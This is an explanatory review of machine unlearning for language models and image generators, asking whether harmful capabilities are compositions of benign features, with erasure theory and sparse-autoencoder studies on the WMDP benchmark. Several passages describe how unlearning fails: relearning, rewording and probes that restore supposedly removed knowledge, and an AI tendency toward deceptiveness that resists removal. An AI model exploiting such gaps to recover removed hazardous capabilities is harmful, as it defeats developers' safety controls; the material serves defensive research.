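# When harmful capabilities are compositions of individually benign internal features

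## What is being claimed, and the terms it needs

Machine unlearning means changing a trained AI model so that it no longer has some chosen knowledge or ability. Interest in it began with privacy law, which in some places lets people demand that their personal data be deleted, and has since spread to safety. Large language models learn from text on nearly every subject, including some where detailed knowledge could help someone do serious harm, and a developer would like to remove that knowledge before releasing the model. Whether this can work depends on how the model stores what it has learned. If a dangerous capability is stored separately, the developer has to find and delete it. Some researchers suspect that it often isn't, and that the model builds the capability from parts that are each harmless and needed for ordinary work.

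Nie, Yao and colleagues (2025) give a harmless example in *Erasing Concept Combinations from Text-to-Image Diffusion Model*. If a developer erases Superman from an image generator, it may still draw a figure that looks like him, because it can still draw a man, blue tights and a red cape, and combine them. To prevent that by deletion, the developer would also have to erase capes, tights or men. The paper mentions Superman only in passing, and its experiments concern everyday concepts that combine into an unwelcome theme. The example is also slightly too simple, because Superman has an emblem on his chest as well as the tights and cape. The main question is how much extra material of that sort a dangerous capability needs beyond its harmless parts.

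Barez, Fu and colleagues (2025) make this claim about language models in *Open Problems in Machine Unlearning for AI Safety*. They describe knowledge as typically local, such as a fact or a pattern. A capability, by contrast, comes from the interaction of many pieces of knowledge, possibly from different fields, and so it spreads across the model's parameters, the numbers set during training. Harmful capabilities might therefore emerge "even from combinations of seemingly harmless knowledge". They worry, for instance, that a model could rebuild a deleted hacking technique from basic programming concepts. But they list this as an open problem, and they offer no experiment on it and no estimate of how often it happens or how large a share of any capability the harmless parts supply. They also claim only that it can happen, so most dangerous capabilities could still depend on a good deal of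 specialized material.

Bogen, Cooper and colleagues (2024), in *Machine Unlearning Doesn't Do What You Think*, reach a related conclusion from a different starting point. They mainly object that people confuse removing information from a model with suppressing it in the model's outputs. A developer can remove particular training data by training a new model without them, but this does not remove what they call latent information, the patterns a model derives from many pieces of data at once. A model trained without a single copyrighted picture of Spiderman may still draw something very close to him. The developer could also leave out comic books, spiders, the human form and the colours red and blue, but that would remove a great deal that nobody meant to delete. Suppression, through further training or a filter on the outputs, gives no assurance about what remains inside the model. Their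 safety example is high school chemistry, which contains enough to derive the formulas of some toxic molecules. A model that knew none of it would be a poor one. This too is an argument from principle, which makes composition plausible but does not measure it.

### Features and activations

A neural network processes an input in a series of layers, and each layer produces a list of numbers for that input, called its activation. A feature is a property of the input, or of the model's intermediate reasoning, that the network represents internally. A feature often corresponds to a direction in the space of activations, and the further the activation lies along that direction, the more strongly the property is present. For example, a language model might have a feature for "this sentence is in French", and an image generator might have one for "red cloth". Composition means that the network represents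 something by the presence of several simpler features together, without a separate feature for the whole.

Networks seem to have use for more features than a layer has numbers. They can fit them in by superposition, which lets the features' directions overlap, so changing one feature disturbs its neighbours. *Hidden not Deleted* (2026) examines this effect in a deliberately tiny model that compresses a list of feature strengths into a shorter list and then reconstructs the original. If further training makes the model's output for some attribute B very small, B may be gone, or a small change might bring it back. An experimenter can measure which is true directly in a model this small, but needs indirect methods in a large language model.

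One of these is the sparse autoencoder, a tool that rewrites an activation as a sum of a few features from a large learned dictionary. An encoder turns the activation x into a much longer list z in which nearly every entry is zero, and a decoder tries to rebuild x from z. Training minimises

‖x − x̂‖² + λ Σ ρ(zᵢ),

where x̂ is the rebuilt activation. The first term penalises a bad reconstruction, the second penalises the use of many entries, and λ sets the balance between them. If all goes well, each entry of z responds to one property that a person can recognise. Ren, Xing and colleagues (2025), in *SoK*, a survey of unlearning for language models, describe how researchers put this to use: they look for entries that are often active on the unwanted material and seldom on anything else, and hold those entries down while the model runs. The technique presupposes that such entries exist. If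 a capability were nothing more than a combination of benign features, every entry active on harmful text would be active on plenty of harmless text as well.

### How developers try to unlearn

An unlearning method starts with a forget set, which contains examples of what the model should lose, and a retain set, which contains examples of what it should keep. Any loss of wanted abilities during unlearning is called collateral damage. In work on image generators, unlearning is more often called concept erasure. *We Should Distinguish Unlearning From Untraining* (Triantafillou, Humayun and colleagues, 2026) describes concept erasure as removing a target concept from a model's internal representations or preventing the model from generating it, while leaving other abilities alone.

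The oldest unlearning method for language models is gradient ascent. Ordinary training adjusts the parameters to raise the probability that the model assigns to each successive word of a text. Gradient ascent lowers those probabilities for text in the forget set, and it treats every word alike. Ren and colleagues give the example of a sentence about who wrote an invented book, *Watermelon on the Moon*. Gradient ascent penalises the phrase "the author of" as heavily as the title, although the model needs that phrase elsewhere. Developers usually add a second term to the objective that rewards good performance on the retain set, which limits the harm.

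Representation misdirection, or RMU, works on activations instead of words. Li, Pan and colleagues (2024), in *The WMDP Benchmark*, introduced it. In the standard form the method minimises

‖h(x_f) − c·u‖² + α‖h(x_r) − h₀(x_r)‖²,

where h is the activation at a chosen layer, h₀ is the activation of the original model at the same layer, x_f and x_r are texts from the forget and retain sets, u is a fixed random direction, c sets how far to push along it, and α weighs the two terms. On hazardous text the layers further on receive something close to noise, and on other text they receive what they always did. Barez and colleagues cite an analysis that traces much of the effect to this noise, which enters when the model detects a harmful context, and so not to any deletion of the knowledge.

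A third approach is to fine-tune the model, or train it further, on substitute data. The substitutes may be refusals ("I don't know"), plausible wrong answers, or the original text with its revealing details changed. In a well-known case that Barez and colleagues describe, researchers replaced the named entities in the Harry Potter books with generic counterparts and trained a model on the result. The model learns to give new answers in place of the old ones, but nothing in the procedure removes the old ones.

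Researchers mostly measure the removal of hazardous knowledge with the Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy (WMDP), a benchmark that Li and colleagues published along with RMU. It consists of 3,668 four-choice questions on biosecurity, cybersecurity and chemistry, and cost more than $200,000 to develop. The questions test precursors, neighbours and components of the hazardous knowledge, because publishing a list of truly dangerous questions would be dangerous. On a small open model, a variant of RMU that steers activations towards those of a self-described novice reduced accuracy on the biology questions from 65.5% to 29.3%, where guessing gives 25%. The model's score on MMLU, a broad test of academic subjects, fell only from 58.5% to 57.0%, but performance dropped steeply in virology and computer security, the two subjects closest to the knowledge targeted for removal. Li and colleagues did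 not attempt unlearning for chemistry because they were unsure that the gain in safety would outweigh the loss of general ability.

The design of WMDP assumes that a dangerous tool is composed of several components, so removing knowledge of the components should make the tool harder to build. Li and colleagues saw that some components also have good uses, so they wrote questions about those that are mainly offensive. This policy is sensible as long as mainly offensive components exist. They also warn that a high score does not make a model dangerous, because the model may lack the reasoning ability to put the components together in the right order.

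### Three pictures of storage

In the simplest picture, a harmful capability is a separate item in the model, with features or parameters that do little else. An image generator would then have a Superman feature, and deleting it would not affect how the model draws capes. The weak version of the composition claim is that a harmful capability uses many shared benign features plus some material specific to it. For Superman, the man, the tights and the cape would be shared, and the emblem would be specific. The strong version is that the capability is only a combination of benign features, with nothing specific to it, and a model that has all of those features has the capability.

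Most research on dual-use knowledge fits the weak version at least as well as the strong one. *Orthogonal Boundary Unlearning for Dual-Use Concepts in Large Language Models* (2026) attributes the damage that unlearning does to benign science to shared vocabulary and reasoning pathways. This sharing is usually called entanglement, the degree to which two domains of knowledge use the same representations or parameters. *Machine Unlearning under Retain-Forget Entanglement* (2026) finds the damage in the retained examples that correlate most strongly with the forget set. Neither observation shows whether anything specific remains once the shared part is subtracted. *Collapse of Irrelevant Representations (CIR) Ensures Robust and Non-Disruptive LLM Unlearning* (2025) makes a stronger claim. It argues that earlier methods disrupt general representations, which harmful and benign capabilities share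 and which further training easily repairs. Its method spares these and targets the representations specific to the unwanted facts. It reports a more than thirtyfold gain in robustness on WMDP, with a thirtyfold reduction in disruption. If this result holds up, unwanted facts, at least, do have specific representations that can be found.

The three pictures imply different experimental results. One relevant experiment is the relearning test, in which researchers train an unlearned model further and measure how quickly the lost knowledge returns.

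| | Collateral damage | Relearning | A model never trained on the harmful data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate item | Little, if the method is precise | After true deletion, about as slow as learning it the first time | Lacks the capability and has no head start on it |
| Weak version | Little if the method hits only the specific remainder, heavy if it hits the shared parts | After true deletion, needs data containing the remainder, but the shared parts speed it up | Lacks the capability but can acquire it quickly from the missing data |
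| Strong version | Unavoidable in any true deletion, since the parts are the capability | If the parts survive, harmless data may be enough to bring it back | Has the capability once it has the parts |

Collateral damage is easy to misread. A blunt method such as gradient ascent will harm neighbouring knowledge even when that knowledge is stored quite separately, because the method changes too much of the model at once. A method that causes no damage may have cleanly deleted a separately stored item, or it may have blocked the output without deleting anything.

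Relearning has a similar weakness as evidence. In benign relearning, a model regains removed knowledge after training on data that does not contain it. Harmless parts may have recombined, or the knowledge may have been stored as a separate item behind a block that the new training undid. Benign relearning is therefore good evidence that the unlearning was shallow, but much weaker evidence about how the model stored the knowledge. The cleanest way to distinguish the weak and strong versions of the claim is to test a model that was never trained on the harmful data, provided that the developer excluded all of it.

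### Where the combining happens, and what gets combined

So far "combination" has meant combination in storage: several features are active together, and their joint presence is the model's representation of the whole. A model can also combine facts while reasoning, and draw a conclusion that it may never have stored. Suppose a developer deletes the fact that Paris is the capital of France, but the model keeps the facts that the Eiffel Tower is in Paris and that the tower is in the capital of France. A model able to reason can infer the deleted fact, even if that fact was stored separately and deleted completely. So evidence that models rebuild removed facts does not by itself support the strong version. Deleting a fact also may not help for long, even when there is evidence that it was stored as a clean, separate item. Barez and colleagues do not distinguish between the two kinds of combination.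 They describe capabilities that spread through the parameters, which concerns storage, and also models that reconstruct what they have lost, which could happen through reasoning instead.

Some of the parts may lie outside the model. Bogen and colleagues point out that a user can put deleted information back through the prompt, and the model can then reason about it as if it had never been deleted. The user may also have every piece but one, and that last piece may be innocuous on its own. Changing what the model stores does not prevent such cases.

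It also matters whether the target is a fact or a skill. The representations that belong to a particular fact are usually relatively rare, and *Collapse of Irrelevant Representations* relies on this to single them out. The same paper acknowledges that tendencies such as deceptiveness are harder to target, because their representations occur throughout the training text. *Model Unlearning Objectives Vary for Distinct Language Functions* (2026) makes a similar distinction between dangerous knowledge and toxic language, and cites a finding that a common form of safety training leaves a model's toxic directions largely in place and teaches the model to bypass them.

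Skills spread even further. Yoon, Jun and No (2026), in *Position*, imagine a developer who has trained a model on mathematical solutions without permission and must now make it unlearn them. The model may fail on all the original problems and still be much better at mathematics than it would have been without that training. They call this remaining ability a derived capability. Facts are therefore likely to fit the separate item or the weak version, and general skills are likely to come closest to the strong version. WMDP, which is multiple-choice, mainly tests facts.

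### Standards of removal

A capability is suppressed when it no longer appears in the model's outputs but the model still contains what is needed to produce it. It is removed when the model is no closer to having the capability than a model that never learned it. Researchers use several standards to judge whether a capability has been suppressed or removed, and a method can meet one standard but fail another.

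The easiest way to test whether a method has removed a capability is to look at the model's outputs. Most studies do this and count the method as successful if the model can no longer answer questions it used to answer. Yoon and colleagues object that a model that refuses everything would also score very well. They add that rewording a question often brings back supposedly forgotten content, and they classify WMDP as a measure of capability suppression, even when papers that use it describe the result as removal.

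Internal probes test a model's activations rather than its outputs. A linear probe, for example, is a simple classifier that tries to predict the answer from the activations. Li and colleagues trained such probes on their unlearned models, found that they did only slightly better than chance, and concluded that the method had not merely hidden the knowledge. But *Suppression or Deletion* (2026) used sparse autoencoders to test twelve unlearning methods on image classifiers, and found that for most of them a large share of the supposedly unlearned information could be restored from the middle layers. Ren and colleagues found that after gradient ascent on invented facts, the model's activations for the forgotten material cluster well away from those for material it had never seen. If the model had really lost the material, the two sets of activations should be similar. A probe that finds nothing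 rules out only the kind of trace it was able to detect.

Speed of relearning is a harder test to pass by accident, and Barez and colleagues include it among the dimensions on which they think researchers should assess unlearning. If the weak version is right, though, a model that has truly lost the specific remainder will still relearn it quickly because it kept the shared parts, and a model that never had the remainder would also learn it quickly. Fast relearning is therefore suspicious only when it is faster than learning in the model that never had the remainder.

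The other standards therefore rest on comparison with a model that never trained on the data, which many researchers call the gold standard. Triantafillou and colleagues distinguish two forms of it. Write A(D) for the model that a training procedure A produces from a dataset D, and let S be the forget set, the examples listed for removal. In the first form, which they call untraining, the goal is a model indistinguishable from A(D∖S), which is trained on everything except the listed examples. In the second, the goal is a model indistinguishable from A(D∖S_full), where S_full contains every example of the concept or behaviour in the training data, listed or not. They reserve the word unlearning for the second form, whereas Yoon and colleagues would reserve it for the first. In practice people use it for both, and for mere suppression too. Dangerous capabilities call for the second, more demanding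 form, because a model trained on D∖S may have learned the same capability from examples that nobody listed.

Even the demanding form is hard to apply in borderline cases, because someone has to decide what belongs in S_full and it is hard to know everything a large dataset contains. Bogen and colleagues show a picture resembling Mickey Mouse from an image generator trained only on openly licensed images. Those images included people's own photographs with Mickey Mouse in them, so the resemblance may not come from composition. A model can also infer facts that are missing from its training data. *Scalable and Robust LLM Unlearning by Correcting Responses with Retrieved Exclusions* (2025) examined the reference model for a benchmark about invented authors. The model had never seen the target facts, but it still produced many of them when asked directly, because it had picked up regularities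 from the rest of the data.

Triantafillou and colleagues accept that their definition covers only concepts for which some well-defined part of the training data can serve as S_full. There may be no such part for a general capability such as edge detection (finding the outlines of things in an image), because a model could learn it from almost any pictures. The same would be true of a capability that fits the strong version. A developer could leave out every harmful document and still get a model that has the capability. An unlearned model that kept the capability in full would then match this reference model and pass.

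## What theory says about erasing a combination

A developer who suspects that a dangerous capability is a combination of harmless features would want to delete the combination and keep the features. Nie and colleagues formally define this task for image generators. Whether it is possible depends on how the network encodes what it represents. Mathematical results for very simple cases show fairly precisely what else is lost when the combination is deleted under each kind of encoding.

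### Composition and superposition

*Distributed Representations* (Olah, 2023), an informal note, considers a group of neurons, each either on or off, that has to represent coloured shapes. The simplest code gives every coloured shape its own neuron, so switching off one neuron removes red circles. A compositional code has neurons for colours and neurons for shapes, and it represents a red circle by turning on "red" and "circle" together. This takes far fewer neurons, but none of them stands for red circles, so the only way to remove red circles is to remove all red shapes or all circles.

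Superposition saves neurons differently. Four on-off neurons have sixteen patterns, enough to give each of sixteen coloured shapes its own. Each coloured shape is again a separate item, though each neuron now helps represent many of them. Olah argues that the two strategies compete for the same space. If features can combine freely, m neurons can hold only m of them, because n such features need 2ⁿ patterns. If the stored items never occur together, the number that fit grows exponentially with m, although reading them out takes a nonlinear step. Networks can mix the strategies because most features are absent most of the time, and combinations that never occur leave patterns unused.

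Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022), in *Toy Models of Superposition*, showed that superposition can arise in tiny models of the kind that *Hidden not Deleted* uses. A network that had to represent five features with two numbers kept only the two most important ones when the features were active most of the time. When each feature was rarely active, the network stored more than two by using overlapping directions, which caused some interference between them. Elhage and colleagues warn that it is very unclear how much of this carries over to real networks.

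Superposition and composition make deletion difficult for different reasons. Under superposition, there is a direction to delete, but it overlaps with the directions of other features. Suppose five features point in five evenly spaced directions in a plane. Deleting one of these directions removes that feature and squeezes the other four onto a single line, where they form two pairs, and the features within each pair point the same way. A network with a dimension for every feature would not have this problem, and Elhage and colleagues suspect that real networks are noisy imitations of such larger networks. Extra dimensions would not help with composition, because a red circle and a red square would still share the same feature for red.

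A linear probe on Olah's plainest code will easily find "red" by adding up the neurons for all the red things, even though the network has no red feature. A successful probe therefore shows that the information is available, but not that the network stores it as a feature.

### A unit for "both"

Networks also compute combinations. Let a and b be features that equal 1 when present and 0 when absent. The unit

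h = max(0, a + b − 1)

equals 1 when both are present and 0 otherwise. Suppose a developer deletes this unit. Later layers no longer receive its signal, but a and b are still there, and anything that has access to both can compute h again. A linear probe can do it by checking whether a + b exceeds 1.5. So deleting the unit suppresses the combination without removing it.

Deleting a instead permanently stops the combination, but it also stops everything else that depended on a. Under the weak version of the composition claim, the unit has another input, e, which nothing else uses, and it fires only when a, b and e are all present. Deleting e therefore disables the unit without affecting anything else, but under the strong version no such input exists.

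### Linear erasure and two coins

A developer might want to remove only the information about the features' combination and leave the features in place. The best-understood tool for this is linear concept erasure, which edits the activations. *LEACE* (Belrose, Schneider-Joseph and colleagues, 2023) gives an exact method. It proves that no linear probe can beat a constant guess about a concept if, and only if, the average activation is the same for examples with and without the concept. Equal averages are enough because, on any convex measure of error (the usual training losses are convex), a linear probe does at least as well on the group averages as on the individual examples. When the averages are equal, the probe's output is the same for both, so it can't do better than a constant guess.

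The method edits an activation x as follows:

r(x) = x − W⁺PW(x − μ).

Here μ is the average activation, W rescales the space so that every direction has equal variance, P projects onto the directions that covary with the concept, and W⁺ undoes the rescaling. Among all linear edits that achieve the guarantee (allowing a constant shift), this one changes the activations least in mean squared distance. *Erasing the Wrong Thing* (2026) points out that it removes at most one direction for a yes-or-no concept. The paper also notes that the guarantee does not rule out a linear score that ranks examples with the concept above examples without it more often than chance, even when the averages are equal.

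An example with two fair coins shows how much this protects against a combination. Let a and b each be 1 for heads and 0 for tails, and let c be 1 when both coins land heads and 0 otherwise.

| a | b | c | a + b | a − b |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 0 |
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | −1 |
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The concept c covaries equally with each coin, so linear erasure removes the direction a + b and leaves a − b. The average of a − b is 0 when both coins land heads and 0 across the other three outcomes, as the guarantee requires. A linear probe trained on a − b can do no better than always predicting c's base rate of one in four.

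The edit damages both harmless features and still does not remove their combination, c. When a − b is 1 or −1, it reveals both coins. Half the time it is 0, which shows only that the coins match, so the best guess of each coin falls from 100% to 75% correct. Some information about c survives, because c is impossible when a − b is 1 or −1 and has probability 1/2 when it is 0. A nonlinear classifier or later layer that can tell zero from non-zero can therefore revise the probability of c from 1/4 to either 0 or 1/2.

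Belrose and colleagues suggest that nonlinear methods may be unnecessary in practice, because interpretability research often finds features in linear subspaces. In the coin example, a and b each have a direction, but c, their product, does not.

### Readers with more than two answers

The later layers of a network also read its activations. In *Log-linear Guardedness and its Implications*, Ravfogel, Goldberg and Cotterell (2022) studied what a further classifier might reveal after linear erasure. They prove that if the classifier sorts activations into two classes, its outputs leak no more about the erased concept than the linear guarantee already allowed. The proof covers a restricted family of readers, which can express only two levels of confidence.

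With more classes, the protection can fail completely. For example, suppose four clusters of points lie in the four quadrants of a plane, one in each, and opposite quadrants share a colour. No straight line separates the colours, but a four-way classifier can identify the quadrant, which determines the colour. Ravfogel and colleagues prove that whenever flat boundaries can divide the space into regions that each contain only one value of the concept, some classifier with enough classes will recover the concept almost entirely. Earlier researchers had argued that a language model's last layer could not recover an erased concept because that layer is linear. They had overlooked that choosing among several scores is a nonlinear step.

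In the experiments, the team removed gender linearly from a language model's activations for short biographies. Ordinary classifiers that chose between two professions then leaked little about gender, but classifiers built to leak it recovered it perfectly with between four and eight classes. This is a worst case, and ordinary classifiers are unlikely to leak as much. Still, a language model chooses among many thousands of tokens after many nonlinear layers, so a linear guarantee at one layer does little to limit what the rest of the model can compute.

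### What perfect erasure costs

Suppose the developer insists on protection against every possible reader. *Fundamental Limits of Perfect Concept Erasure* (2025) puts a price on this in bits. If the edited activation Z carries no information at all about the concept A, then the information it keeps about the original activation X obeys

I(Z; X) ≤ H(X | A),

where the right-hand side is the uncertainty about X that remains once A is known. Two coins hold 2 bits. Learning c takes away 0.81 of them, so perfect erasure of c can keep at most 1.19. Linear erasure kept 1.5 bits, which is 0.31 over the limit, and 0.31 bits is exactly what it still gives away about c.

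For the coins, an eraser can reach the limit only by misreporting some outcomes. Whenever both coins land heads, it has to report one of the other three outcomes at random, so one report in four is wrong. A deterministic eraser would have to give the same output for every input. The paper's experiments on synthetic data show a milder form of this tradeoff. Linear methods kept most of the information but leaked the concept, while earlier nonlinear methods hid it but also lost much of the other information.

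*Principled Nonlinear Concept Erasure and Steering* (Simai, Ravfogel and Shaham, 2026) proves a more hopeful theorem. It models an activation as X = f(U, C), where C is the concept and U is everything else, and assumes that each activation corresponds to just one such pair. Perfect erasure can then keep all of U, provided that U and C are statistically independent. If U contains information about C, erasing all of C must also remove some of U. In the paper's simulation, small departures from independence did only a little harm.

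"Both heads" fails the independence condition. Only one outcome is possible when c is true, and three are possible when it is false, so nothing in the pair can vary independently of c and also account for the rest. "The coins match" meets the condition. The first coin is independent of whether they match, so an eraser can keep the first coin and remove every trace of the match. But it has to discard the second coin, because anyone with both coins can see whether they match. The theorem preserves the amount of other information, but this doesn't ensure that both harmless features survive.

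Wang, Ebrahimpour-Boroojeny and colleagues (2026), in *You Can't Have It Both Ways*, approach the cost through geometry. They treat a concept as a region in an image generator's activation space, and write κ for the share of the target's region that other concepts also occupy. Let ε be the highest chance that any prompt still produces the target, γ the average shift in activations for the other concepts, and L a constant for how sharply the generator's output responds to such shifts. They prove that

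γ ≥ κ(1 − ε)/L.

Perfect erasure and perfect preservation cannot both be achieved if κ is above zero, but at zero the bound disappears and clean erasure is possible in principle. κ was estimated at 0.27 for castles and 0.89 for dogs. Of the thirteen erasure methods tested, none suppressed more than 90% of direct requests while preserving more than 80% of neighbouring concepts, averaged over five targets. The most aggressive method preserved 32% for the neighbours of castles and 2% for the neighbours of dogs.

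The theorem depends heavily on the assumption that a successful edit must move the activation of every prompt that falls inside the target's region. If the target is horses, a donkey prompt whose activation falls in the horse region must move too. The bound would not apply to a method that could tell the two apart using information from outside the measured layer. Wang and colleagues checked the assumption on six existing methods, which makes it credible for those, but better methods might not satisfy it. They also tested only everyday objects, not harmful concepts.

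Other theorems show that erasure can do damage for reasons unrelated to composition. According to *Are We Really Measuring Forgetting?* (2026), a developer can undo fine-tuning to remove the knowledge it added without reducing the model's earlier abilities. For knowledge from the original training, there is no earlier state to restore, and under the paper's assumptions every successful edit reduces some performance elsewhere. *Why Forget-Only Unlearning Needs Memorization* (2026) proves that a method with access only to the forget set cannot, in general, both closely match retraining and leave a useful model. Training sets that share the same unwanted examples can produce quite different models when retrained without them, and a single output cannot be close to all of those models. These results would also apply to a capability that the model stored as a separate item, so even provably unavoidable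 damage is weak evidence of composition.

### The case for separability

The limits above depend on how much the target shares with everything else, and some researchers think it has enough features of its own to work with. In *MeGU*, Wang, Huang and colleagues (2026) describe an unlearning method for image classifiers. They assume that each concept corresponds to a set of features. A dinosaur and a wolf share some features, and each has some that the other lacks. To make a classifier forget dinosaurs, the method trains two patterns of noise, one to disrupt the dinosaur's unique features and one to reinforce the shared ones. It also relabels dinosaur images as a similar class, using a multimodal language model to judge similarity. The paper reports more thorough forgetting than with earlier methods and better performance on the retained classes.

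This is the weak version in set notation, and the paper offers the link from features to concepts as a hypothesis. Its definition compares only two concepts at a time, which makes uniqueness too easy to find. Superman has a cape that a ballet dancer lacks and tights that a wizard lacks, but only his emblem is missing from both. On the strong version, every feature of a harmful concept would appear in at least one harmless concept, and no number of pairwise comparisons can rule that out.

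Kwon, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *AI Engram*, make a bolder claim, that a developer can compute the trace a concept has left in the weights and subtract it. Take a layer with weight matrix M. Let A be a matrix recording how strongly the target examples use each direction of the layer's input (an uncentred covariance), and let B be the same for all other examples. The trace is

T = M A (A + B)†,

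where † marks a generalised inverse. In the simplest case, where A and B share the same axes, the formula takes out of each direction the fraction of its total use that the target accounts for. It removes a direction entirely if only the target uses it, and halves one that the target and the rest use equally. The traces of different concepts add up, so a developer can compute them once and subtract any selection without further training.

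The results are good when the target is specific. In a classifier trained on ten kinds of object, subtracting the trace of one kind removed that kind and left the other nine intact. In a small language model trained on facts about invented authors, subtraction cut a measure of exact memorisation to 0.028, while no competing unlearning method got below 0.09, and the model kept 93% on a measure of general usefulness. Subtraction did worse on privacy, scoring 0.65 against 0.95 for the best of the slower, iterative methods. Classes and facts therefore seem to leave traces distinct enough to subtract.

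The adding up is not itself evidence of this, because it follows from the formula and would hold for any division of the training data into groups, however entangled. The result is also different for a pure combination. If a layer passes the two coins straight through and the target is "both heads", the formula shrinks a + b to a third of its size and leaves a − b alone. All four outcomes remain distinct, so a reader can still identify c every time. Kwon and colleagues acknowledge more generally that where memories overlap, the method reduces the shared directions and does not cleanly divide them.

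### The assumptions that decide

These theorems don't contradict each other, but they make different assumptions about the target. For a real network, the main question is how much a dangerous capability overlaps with harmless ones and whether that overlap is necessary.

Some sharing is avoidable. In *Entangled Representations Amplify Collateral Damage in Unlearning*, Wybitul, Rudner and Schroeder de Witt (2026) trained six small language models on the same Wikipedia text. For a varying part of the training, they let biology articles update only a small, reserved group of parameters, which made the representations of biology more distinct from the rest. They then unlearned biology in all six models. At equal levels of forgetting, the ordinary model lost about four times as much on other subjects as the most disentangled models did under two unlearning methods, and 1.3 times as much under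 another, where the difference was within the noise. Since the text was the same, much of the ordinary model's entanglement came from how it was trained, not from the nature of biology. They caution that their intervention may also have changed other properties of the models. In *Obliviator Reveals the Cost of Nonlinear Guardedness in Concept Erasure*, Akbari, Afshari and Boddeti (2026) found something similar without special training. Erasure that holds against nonlinear readers preserved more when they applied it to the better-separated representations of more capable models.

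Other sharing follows from what the concept is. For example, no training procedure can make "both heads" independent of the coins. A dangerous capability is like "both heads" to the extent that it follows from its harmless parts, and like biology in the Wikipedia experiment to the extent that it consists of further facts that the model happens to store among harmless ones. Measurements of overlap cannot distinguish these cases, and they are not very stable. In *You Can't Have It Both Ways*, κ for castles is 0.27 in one image generator and 0.72 in another, although the concept is the same.

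All of this mathematics also assumes a fixed list of elementary features. If a feature that looks unique to the target is itself a combination of shared ones, separability depends on a smaller remainder. Only studies of trained networks can settle whether real features are indivisible in this sense.

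## What studies of internal features show in language models

If a language model has features specific to hazardous knowledge, a sparse autoencoder should be able to find them. Researchers have mostly looked for such features while trying to make models unlearn something, and much of the evidence comes from small open models.

Autoencoders find recognisable features in both language models and image generators. Anthropic found features for cities, people, lithium and immunology in Claude 3 Sonnet. Ronge and Maier (2026) reproduced the basic results on Llama 3.1, an open model. Their replication included steering, in which an experimenter changes the strength of a feature to change what the model writes. Immunology is an example of a benign feature that could combine with others to form a harmful capability, because it is useful in medicine and dangerous biology would also draw on it.

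### Correlation, ablation and steering

The easiest evidence to gather is correlational. A researcher runs hazardous and harmless texts through the model and records which features are active on each. In *Using Dictionary Learning Features as Classifiers*, which they present as preliminary work, Bricken, Marcus and colleagues trained classifiers on such records to distinguish harmful from harmless prompts about biological weapons. The classifiers did about as well as others trained on the raw activations, and a very simple version used three features, each for a separate topic. This looks like composition, since several topics together indicate harm. But another feature that strongly affected the result was active on instructions about academic formatting. It counted towards "harmless" because, in the synthetic training data, the prompts that asked for italics and a word count were mostly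 harmless. Correlation can show that a feature separates one set of texts from another, but not whether the model uses the feature to answer questions, and other texts might produce a different list of features.

Ablation sets a feature to zero while the model runs. If the model then does worse at a task, it was using the feature for that task. If its performance doesn't change, the feature may be irrelevant, or the model may be able to reach the same answer without it.

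Steering can push a feature to a value it would never normally take, such as a large negative number. If the output changes, this shows that the feature's direction can influence the model. It is weaker evidence about what the model does without steering, because a large enough push in almost any direction will disrupt a network.

### Unlearning with single features

Farrell, Lau and Conmy (2024), in *Applying Sparse Autoencoders to Unlearn Knowledge in Language Models*, found that ablation and steering gave very different results. They tested two small versions of Gemma, Google's open model, on the biology questions from WMDP. A model can answer a four-choice question correctly by luck, so they kept only the questions it got right in all 24 orderings of the options. For the first model, 172 of 1,273 questions remained.

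One feature was active on text about evolution, natural selection and adaptation. The model correctly answered a question about antibiotic resistance in captive bats with a probability above 99%, and setting the feature to zero made no noticeable difference. Holding the feature at negative values began to lower the probability of the right answer at around −10, and by −20 the model gave one particular wrong answer with a probability above 99%. Its accuracy on unrelated subjects did not fall.

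The model did not need this feature to answer the question, although steering strongly against it could override the answer. A model that had lost the knowledge would probably have spread its probability over the four options, but this model became almost certain of a wrong one. The feature and the question both concern ordinary biology. WMDP deliberately tests knowledge closely related to hazardous knowledge, so even a clear result would be weak evidence about how a model stores anything dangerous.

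To make the model unlearn the answers to more questions, the team selected features that were often active on hazardous text and rarely on Wikipedia, and set the activations of ten, twenty or fifty of them far below zero at once. This lowered the WMDP score about as much as RMU, which pushes activations on hazardous text towards a random direction. It harmed the model's answers to unrelated questions on subjects such as history and geography more than RMU did, but harmed its prediction of ordinary web text less.

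Farrell and colleagues also tested whether the content of the features mattered. They used the biology features to determine when to intervene, but pushed along the directions of randomly chosen features. This worked much worse in one of the two models but just as well in the other. In that second model, the biology features may have done little more than detect biology, after which any large disturbance was enough. They add that their method changes only the activations and leaves the original knowledge in the weights.

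Later methods have been more selective about when to intervene. Khoriaty and Shportko (2025), in *Don’t Forget It! Conditional Sparse Autoencoder Clamping Works for Unlearning*, reduced a small Gemma model's ability to answer harmful questions while keeping its performance on harmless ones. *SAEs Can Improve Unlearning* (2025) adds a classifier to determine whether to intervene on each input, and reports better results than earlier unlearning with autoencoders. These gains show that the side effects in the first experiments came partly from imprecise intervention. They don't show that the hazardous knowledge has its own location in the model, because a method that detects a subject and then blocks the answer would produce the same gains.

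### Training a model to stop using features

An intervention that operates only while the model runs is of little use if the developer publishes the weights, because users need not include it. *Model Unlearning via Sparse Autoencoder Subspace Guided Projections* (2025) therefore uses features to direct changes to the weights. Ashuach, Arad and colleagues (2026), in *CRISP*, do this in a way that bears directly on whether hazardous features exist. Their method first looks for features that are active on many more words of the target text than of the benign text. It then keeps only those for which

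A(target) / A(benign) ≥ 3,

where A is the feature's total activation over a set of texts. For biology, the target texts are abstracts on expert-level virology, and the benign texts cover biology in general. The method then trains the model to lower the selected features on the target text, while keeping its activations on the benign text close to the original ones. A third, smaller term in the objective keeps its writing coherent.

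The results for Llama-3.1-8B are good. Multiple-choice questions at high school and college level tested related biology, and another language model scored the fluency of short continuations from 0 to 2.

| | Hazardous biology | Related biology | MMLU | Fluency |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 68.29% | 76.81% | 61.15% | 1.24 |
| RMU | 34.54% | 67.75% | 59.50% | 0.56 |
| CRISP | 30.93% | 74.13% | 60.28% | 0.77 |

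On a smaller Gemma model, CRISP cut the model's score on hazardous knowledge from 55.26% to 29.67%, while its score on related biology fell by less than one point. CRISP's advantage over RMU was smaller in cybersecurity.

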